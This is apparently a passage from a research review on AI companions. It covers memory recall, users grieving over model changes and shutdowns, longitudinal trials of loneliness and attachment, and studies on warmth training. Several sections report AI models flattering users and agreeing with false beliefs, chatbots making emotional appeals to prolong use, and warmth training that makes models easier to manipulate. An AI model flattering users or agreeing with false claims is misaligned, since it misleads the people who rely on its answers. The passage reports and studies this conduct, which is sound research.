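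Sumida and colleagues suggest that some crashes build up slowly, as a person's behaviour drifts from its usual pattern, and that an agent could act on the drift before a crash. The best evidence is the forecast for comfort with self-disclosure, which scored more than twice the frequency of such crashes, but there were only 18 of them. Because the detection program could also use the earlier sessions, its worse result on the same crashes may be a sign of noise.

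The researchers also found that enjoyment stayed up after 21 of 28 surges but returned to its earlier level after only 11 of 21 crashes. They report this difference as highly significant, though an ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about .1. An agent that changed its behaviour whenever one of these programs raised an alarm would usually be responding to a false one.

### Accurate but unwelcome

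AI companions can fail by bringing up a memory at the wrong moment, as well as by forgetting details such as a cat's name. Guo and colleagues asked eight users of AI companions about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unprompted. One user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked, "are you okay?", because the user had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and was reminded not to have anything cold. In a role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death fight to comfort the user about a remembered fear of thunder.

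All three companions had their facts right but could not tell whether a fact suited the moment. Someone who was sad and is now singing may want to stop thinking about the sadness, and the question reminds them of it. A companion can also apply an accurate detail too broadly. One user complained that a companion always treated them as introverted, although they were sometimes outgoing.

The recollections users liked tended to continue an earlier conversation or scene. One user praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Another described a character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had in an earlier scene. In both cases, the companion used the memory without announcing that it remembered. Users also disliked having to repeat things they had already explained, so a companion that never mentioned the past would also fail them.

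Permission is also hard to get right. One user wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. But a question that names the memory, such as "May I bring up your divorce?", raises the subject before the user has agreed to discuss it.

Guo and colleagues turned these accounts into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model should check whether it is still true and about the right person, whether the user would permit its use, whether it would improve the reply, why this is the right moment to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

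Reconsider was tested on 80 invented situations with five models. In one, a user who had worried for weeks about an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. Without Reconsider, DeepSeek's model brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about failing by suggesting the user put them aside. With it, the model congratulated the user and suggested a good meal or a film. In another situation, Reconsider made xAI's Grok too cautious. The user was losing sleep over "that thing", and Grok said it couldn't tell what this meant instead of suggesting the two worries it had on record as possibilities.

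Two AI models compared replies written with and without Reconsider. GPT-6 Pro preferred the replies written with it in 36.5% of pairs and those written without it in 21.3%. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. This is weak evidence that users would prefer replies written with Reconsider, because no people judged the replies, the two models gave the same verdict on only 220 of 400 pairs, and the situations came from the same interviews as the instructions.

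Much of the benefit may also come from Reconsider's general advice on conversation rather than from memory. In a further comparison, Guo and colleagues gave both versions this advice, and DeepSeek's net advantage fell from 41 points to 10 with one judge and from 35 to 9 with the other.

### Jokes that belong to two people

Friends also remember together by reusing nicknames and private jokes, and Ueno proposes that AI companions do the same. In her example, an AI responds to an absurd mishap by saying it "cannot be helped" and adding a raccoon emoji. After a few more mishaps, the raccoon alone can convey that nobody is to blame, that the speaker is mildly exasperated, and that the two of them have dealt with such mishaps before.

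An ordinary store of facts can't safely support shared jokes, because it doesn't record how they came about. Ueno's design would keep a history of who proposed an expression, whether the user accepted it, how its meaning changed and whether it had gone stale. In her prototype for the Apple Watch, a language model classifies the evidence in the conversation, but fixed rules determine whether the stored symbol is updated, which prevents the model from treating its own joke as a shared one.

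Ueno has not tested whether private expressions bring people closer to an AI. She cites research in which friends who shared a larger number of them also felt more solidarity, but the closeness could also explain the expressions, since close friends have more time and reason to invent them.

### When the agent itself changes

A companion can seem like a stranger even with all its memories intact if the model that uses them changes. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning them. Companions that had flirted with users now answered, "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

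*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* analyses 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. The daily number of negative posts rose from about 23 before the update to 141 after it. The daily number of positive posts rose from 24 to 60, though many of these were jokes or fond memories of the old Replika. Posts with words that suggest mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and 40 of the posts linked the sadness to losing the Replika altogether.

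Users wrote about refunds as well as grief. The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the change and 321 after it, and people can be angry about losing a feature they paid for without being emotionally attached to the AI. A survey in the same paper helps separate this anger from grief. In it, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for ever. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) or any other product in the survey, though less than a pet (75). These users came from Replika's official forums, so they were probably keener than most Replika users.

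The researchers also ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Those who imagined an update that made their companion cold rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for an update that changed nothing. The rating fell from 51 to 39 if they could restore the old version. In another experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's understanding of language raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. People may predict their own grief badly, but these results suggest that even an improvement can feel like a loss.

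### Soulmate: time to say goodbye

In September 2023, users of the companion app Soulmate learned that it would close in about a week, as Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University saw them discussing it online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. This let her question 58 users in the days around the closure rather than rely on their memories much later.

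Syracuse University reports that a few users were only disappointed by the end of Soulmate, while others were deeply distraught and turned to one another for support. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes Banks's explanation that how users coped depended on what they thought the companion was. They described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. Users who thought of the companion as a personality that could exist anywhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in Soulmate mourned it as dead.

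### GPT-4o: a general assistant with a following

Unlike Soulmate and Replika, which sold companionship, OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model. It had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). After protests, OpenAI restored it within days as an option. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of the user's choice. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

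Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had named the companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others compared the new model to a stranger. Lai found that posts describing the change as forced were more likely to mention users' rights but no more likely to mention grief. Resentment at having no choice therefore seems partly separate from attachment.

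Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted them, and about 40% of those it could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
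| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Style came up almost three times as often as personal support and shared history. For these users, whether the model still felt like the same partner seems to have depended more on how it talked than on what it knew about them. That would explain why saved memories could not make up for a change of model.

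### Moving a companion

Many users nevertheless tried to move their companions to new software. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is a close reading of about 800 posts on companion loss from five Reddit communities. Many users spoke of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." They saved chat logs, character descriptions and summaries, and gave them to a new model to restore the companion's "essence".

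Some users reported success in restoring their companions, but for others, believing they could repair the loss made it harder to accept. One user kept loading archived conversations and letters into new models, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and said they couldn't stop. People who considered the loss final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. These posts can't show that hope prolongs grief, since the most attached users may also be the most hopeful.

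Companies can make it easier or harder for users to move their characters to another app. In July 2026, new Chinese rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", as Sixth Tone reports. Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features the day the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to its sister app, Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers were not connected.

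### How real was the bond?

Some users clearly suffered, but nobody knows how many. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. Indifferent users had no reason to join a campaign, and those who did join had an incentive to sound desperate. Neither study followed users long enough to see whether their distress lasted or their wellbeing declined.

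Users spent hours exporting conversations and rebuilding a character, although other chatbots were available immediately. These actions are more convincing evidence of attachment than the strength of the users' language. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives. If these people had wanted only a pleasant listener, a capable replacement should have satisfied more of them. The bond was real in the sense that they were attached to what they understood as a particular partner.

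Users' reluctance to give up the partner does not show that it knew them well. Some FitTrack users had also been reluctant to give up Laura, although all her lines were scripted.

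## 2023–2026: what studies lasting weeks or months find

People who mourn a companion chatbot are usually those who stayed with it, so their grief is a poor guide to how an ordinary newcomer will fare. Finding that out requires following people for weeks or months, including those who get bored. Such studies examine whether people keep using the agent, whether the bond deepens, and whether they are better off. These outcomes can differ, since someone can open an app every night out of habit while liking it less, or grow fond of a companion that does nothing for their loneliness.

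In a nationally representative survey, about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month (cited in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*).

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily. Far more used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68%) than apps designed for companionship (5%). *AI Companions* (2026), a report by Jeff Hancock, Diyi Yang and colleagues from Stanford University's Tech Impact and Policy Center, similarly describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category".

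### Do people keep using the agent?

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The study was completed by 155 people. They did their task on 6.6 days a week on average, but the researchers paid them, added bonuses for near-daily use and checked their screenshots.

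Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the Replika users (22%) had continued using the app at all after the study, compared with 40 of the word-game players (62%). At the time of the survey, six people (9%) were still using Replika and 26 (40%) were still playing the word game.

The games are a demanding comparison because they offer a new puzzle every day and some participants may have played them before. The researchers also asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which ruled out much of the self-disclosure that usually deepens a relationship. Still, most people stopped using Replika within weeks, so it is not strongly habit-forming for the average person. People assigned to use Mitsuku had lost interest in much the same way.

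People who have already chosen a companion stay much longer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform of chatbots with invented personalities, and 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots. But everyone in the sample had already used the platform for over a month, and about half for more than a year, so the sample left out people who quit early. The 743 who did not take the second survey may also have differed from those who did, although many had left the website through which the researchers recruited them.

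People who had made chatbots a larger part of daily life at the start were more likely to be using them a year later (odds ratio 1.95). Using them mainly for companionship (1.03) and disclosing more to them (0.85) did not significantly predict continued use. Habit may therefore explain continued use at least as well as closeness does.

Social use does not seem to grow steadily across the population either. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that in each survey, 26% to 30% of them said they used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The average frequency of social use did not change significantly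 over the year.

Usage figures can also exaggerate the user's part in keeping a relationship going. *RealCompanion* (2026) analyses real conversations between ten people and a companion app. The AI opened the conversation on 217 of 430 days, with each person's days counted separately. Someone who answers such a message counts as an active user, even if they had not thought about the companion that day. Zhang and colleagues note that some chatbots also make emotional appeals or try to prolong conversations.

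Someone who uses a companion app for a year may not have the same companion throughout, because the platform controls the companion's model, memory and content policies, as *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had changed any of these during their study.

### Does the bond deepen?

The best evidence comes from a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who varied how strongly a model tried to build a relationship. They define a relationship-seeking model as one that jokes, claims to have its own feelings and experiences, discloses more about itself over time, and signals that it is invested in the user.

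They produced this behaviour with a steering vector. As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B behaved as usual. At λ = 1 it was warmest, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Written instructions can also make a model warm or cold, but users can override them more easily than steering by asking the model to behave differently.

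The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 people, chosen to resemble the British population, to one of five doses. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. The table compares the warm models (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

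| Rating | Warm minus cold, average over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The warm models' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
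| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change |

People found the warm models more engaging at first but gradually got used to them, and slowly came to like the cold ones more. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already behaves like a model at a dose of 0.28.

They interpret these trends as participants wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. But the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching farewell more than steadily growing attachment.

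Kirk and colleagues also classified people by their individual trends. In 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. However, sadness rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show this combination even if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share was lower because sadness and liking tended to rise together, as they might in an ordinary friendship.

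The comparison between doses is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to models. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show the dependency pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. These were one-tailed tests. With a two-tailed test, the first result would be right at the usual threshold for significance, while the second would still be clearly significant.

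At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This is a slightly better test of attachment than the one in FitTrack, where a sentimental farewell required nothing extra from users. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a parallel study of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. Overall, warm models did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

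Unlike the study of InteLLA, the experiment also compared participants whose model had memory with participants whose model did not. They noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. Yet memory made the AI seem only 3 points more like a friend and had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Even without memory, warm models seemed 13 points more personalized than cold ones, so people may mistake friendliness for being remembered. A month of short conversations may also be too little for a shared history to matter much.

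Guingrich and Graziano describe a smaller, five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues randomly assigned 149 people either to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or to use AI and the internet as usual. People in the chatbot group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also came to like spending time with other people more.

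Relationships with chatbots showed modest signs of deepening over a year in Zhang and colleagues' study. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the end, the number who described the relationship partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. But the shares who described a supportive companion (40% to 42%) or a romantic or intimate partner (3.3% to 3.6%) hardly changed. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later disclosed more and used them more for companionship, much as social penetration theory would predict. These figures exclude the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whose relationships had presumably faded.

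### Are people better off?

Most trials have found little measurable effect on loneliness or wellbeing. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm model instead of a cold one changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The effect on social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average differences between warm and cold models. Warm models improved people's mood more than cold ones right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month.

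People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But the emotional-subjects group was no worse off than people in the parallel study who had talked to the AI once, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between people who used Replika and people who played word games in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships, although with fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 out of 5) and after two, but not after three. Replika may have made them more eager to see other people or left them unsatisfied.

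The same study gives a reason to be careful with users' own reports of benefit. People who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika were more likely to say it helped their relationships with others (a correlation of .71 on the last day), but they did not score significantly better on a separate questionnaire about their social health.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial, also lasting four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The revised version of the paper reports that neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In its summary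 of the trial, however, OpenAI reports that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence.

Everyone in that trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it. People who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, but those who were already struggling may have talked to it more. The links were also weak, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.03 according to Guingrich and Graziano, who cite the first version of the paper.

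Researchers at the University of British Columbia asked 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence in a journal every day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

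The comparison was not quite even, because the students and the chatbot differed in more than their text messages. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend on campus, which is a good reason to prefer a person.

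The largest trial found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. The experiment, from the economic research network CESifo, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks, as described in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A sample of that size can detect very small effects, so the harm could be small.

In contrast, a six-week trial found that college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion app reported better emotional and general wellbeing than those put on a waiting list, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. The trial randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to the two groups. People on a waiting list know that they are missing out, which can exaggerate the benefit. The result may also not apply to apps that mainly offer company, because this one delivered short wellbeing exercises.

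Results from year-long studies of people's own chatbot use look less favourable. In the second survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients, someone whose use was one standard deviation heavier would be expected to have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through time spent with others.

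Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that chatbots displace time people would otherwise spend with each other. But they measured time with others only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who sees few people because of an illness might both turn to a chatbot and feel worse, which would produce the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that an earlier Stanford study also linked emotional support from AI companions to lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks. Other causes of unhappiness are hardest to rule out in this group.

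Folk and Dunn surveyed people four times, four months apart, which let them examine the order of events. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people whose use increased tended to report more isolation at the next survey. However, they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse was not true.

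The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, and fewer than half of their 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

### Relief tonight and loneliness over a year

Short experiments have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and that companions helped mainly by making people feel heard. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the research as five experiments with adults recruited online. Companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and also did so in a week-long experiment, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving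 Targets* reports.

The short-term results are compatible with the year-long ones, partly because the studies measure different things. A short experiment can detect a change in how lonely someone feels today, while Folk and Dunn asked people about the past four months. Lonely people also have more reason to use an AI companion.

A survey can find that heavy users of AI companions are much lonelier than light users even if every conversation helps. In an invented example, suppose a conversation lowers loneliness by one point on a 10-point scale for that day and has no later effect. Maya would otherwise score 7 every day and talks to a companion on 20 days out of 30. Leo would otherwise score 3 and talks to one on 3 days. Over the 30 days, Maya's loneliness averages 6.3 and Leo's averages 2.9.

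Comparing people with themselves over time removes the lasting difference between Maya and Leo, but not the effect of changes in their lives. If Leo gradually loses touch with friends during the year, he may talk to the companion more by spring and feel even lonelier by summer. The increase in use would come before the increase in loneliness but would not cause it. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moves and breakups, but gradually losing touch with friends would not count as one.

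A companion could also help each evening and still do harm over a year. If Leo stays in to talk to it when he might have gone out, he gets some relief every time but may lose a friendship. An experiment that lasts a week will end before this happens. The relief may also weaken with use, as the mood improvement did in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

Random assignment can separate these explanations because it makes the groups similar at the start. It shows the average effect of asking people to use a certain chatbot for a certain time instead of doing something else. But it may not show what happens to someone who turns to a companion chatbot after a divorce and talks to it for hours a day. Year-long surveys include such people but cannot establish what caused their loneliness. A better study would recruit lonely people who want a companion chatbot, randomly give half of them access, offer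 the rest another form of support, and follow everyone for a year.

### Attachment, addiction or fondness

Someone can be fond of a companion, and even miss it, without being attached to it in the psychological sense. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. It uses the classic definition of attachment, which has four parts:

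- wanting to stay close to the other party;
- turning to them for comfort in distress;
- using them as a secure base from which to explore the world;
- feeling distressed when separated from them.

Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm, so frequent use or reliance alone does not qualify. Impram and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One of the studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and about 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot, but support alone does not meet the definition of attachment.

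The review covers literature from 2010 to 2025, but not exhaustively. The records of the original search were lost, so the researchers had to check and partly rebuild the set of studies. The review gives good reason not to call every bond an attachment or every heavy user an addict, but it cannot show that attachment and addiction never occur.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* takes the opposite view, that companions are real attachment figures. It argues in part that they provide comfort by relieving loneliness. But feeling better after a conversation that a researcher arranged does not show that someone would turn to the companion when distressed.

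The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues found partial evidence of attachment. Sadness when conversations ended resembles distress at separation, and wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions resembles seeking comfort. The ratings did not cover whether the AI gave people the confidence to explore. The researchers' dependency pattern does not establish problematic use either, because people can fit it without losing control or suffering harm.

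The Stanford report treats the overall effect of AI companions as an open question. It lists possible benefits, such as less loneliness and a chance to practise social skills, and the risks of dependency, isolation and manipulation. It calls for more longitudinal evidence from academics and closer partnerships with companies, which hold the data on real use. Stanford organized the workshop behind the report with Anthropic, and two Anthropic employees are among its authors, but the report's caution is consistent with the mixed results of the trials.

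### The longest controlled evidence

| Study | People and comparison | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults recruited online; companion, person or other activity | Up to 1 week | Relief similar to that from talking to a person |
| UBC Psychology | 296 students; chatbot, human peer or journal | 2 weeks | Loneliness fell about 9% with a human peer; chatbot no better than journal |
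| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults; Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant effect on loneliness; 22% continued with Replika, 62% with the games |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults; different ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No significant effect of condition; heavier users had worse outcomes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults; warm or cold models | 4 weeks | Sadness at parting 6 points higher with warm models; no difference in emotional health |
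| CESifo experiment, reported by Osmonbekov | More than 12,000 French adults | 4 weeks | Chatbot conversations may increase loneliness |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 adults; social chatbot use or usual habits | 5 weeks | Attachment rose, dependence did not |
| Wellness app trial | 486 students; app or waiting list | 6 weeks | Better wellbeing with the app |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults; no assigned groups | 12 months | Use and isolation each predicted the other; use did not predict lower social connection |
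| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 at follow-up; no assigned groups | About 12 months | 75% of those who returned still used chatbots; indirect link with wellbeing about −0.02 |

The longest that any of these controlled trials shows people sustaining a bond with a language-model chatbot is five weeks. That trial, by Chandra and colleagues, had only 149 participants, and the researchers encouraged those in the chatbot group to use it every day. The longest such period in a large trial is four weeks. The wellness app trial was longer, but its result concerns wellbeing, not the bond. Before language models, users of the robot coach Autom kept using it for about seven weeks in a much smaller trial. Relationships with chatbots can last for years, but the evidence for this comes from people who chose their companion and stayed with it.

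## 2023–2026: when a user's trust in a relational agent is warranted

A bond can make people trust an agent more without making the agent more trustworthy. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a 23-year-old woman who told her AI boyfriend that she gave up easily when things got hard. The companion replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She accepted this, trusted the companion more and began to ask for its judgment more often. It could have given the same reply to someone about to abandon medical treatment.

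A user's trust in a companion agent is unwarranted if the agent often gives bad advice or serves its maker's interests at the user's expense. Researchers have looked for both problems.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal language and validation, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Mistral Small, Qwen, GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama.

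Researchers asked language models 1,625 questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, before and after training the models to be warmer. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, a relative increase of about 60%.

The researchers also repeated the questions with personal remarks or false beliefs added. The table combines several of their analyses.

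| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. They could also be evasive without quite agreeing. In the Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the same title, a warm model asked whether coughing prevents heart attacks calls it "an interesting response".

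In the paper's abstract, the increase in errors is 10 to 30 points. The averages in the table range from 5 to 12 points, so the abstract's range describes the worse cases.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. This training's effect ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the test conditions. Instructing a model to be warm,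 without training, also tended to raise errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made a stronger claim in its title and tested cold training on only two models. The newer wording, "can reduce accuracy", fits the evidence better, because commercial developers may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. The experiment also had no users, so it shows that warm models make more mistakes, but not how much more people rely on a mistake when a warm model makes it.

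### Is warmth the cause, or the training?

Any further training can make a model worse at tasks the new material doesn't cover. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore added a comparison that the Oxford experiment lacked. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm versions of them.

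The neutral training lowered accuracy about as much as the warm training did. On trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, which both studies tested, the three models' average accuracy fell from 66% to 59% after neutral training and to 60% after warm training.

This is a good reason to doubt that warmth explains all the accuracy loss in small models. But it does not explain why the Oxford group's cold models, which were larger, kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, which may have done more harm regardless of tone.

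Their next experiment suggests that a model can be both warm and factually accurate. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Even with warm replies throughout, average accuracy on the same three subjects stayed at 65%. However, the warm models' scores fell by 9 to 23 points on an honesty test, which measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

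Other models were trained to vary their tone: warm for emotional support, professional for medicine, and firm when users were mistaken. Honesty rose by 20 points in one model and fell by 6 and 8 points in the others. The firm replies also showed how to disagree, so they may have taught these models more than tone. Even so, the results suggest that warmth does more harm when a model uses it in every reply. Neither approach eliminated sycophancy. The Llama model trained to vary its tone resisted the user's view in only about 10% of test cases, up from 4%.

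Warmth may also affect safety in ways that the Oxford tests did not detect. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful material. In experiments on four models, they reduced the problem by training on conversations in which disagreeable users get warm replies that calm the situation. The weakness may therefore come partly from how developers build the training data rather than from warmth itself.

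### Being kind without giving in

A team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help writing a complaint. A sycophantic agent agrees that the delay was deliberate. A cold agent points out that there is no proof but ignores the team lead's frustration. A good agent acknowledges the frustration and says that the motive is unknown.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, use this example to explain why they score sycophancy separately from how a model handles feelings. They tested eight recent models with 390 scenarios about sycophancy and 110 about feelings. In each conversation, a simulated user sends five messages, adapting the pressure to the model's replies, and another AI model scores the result.

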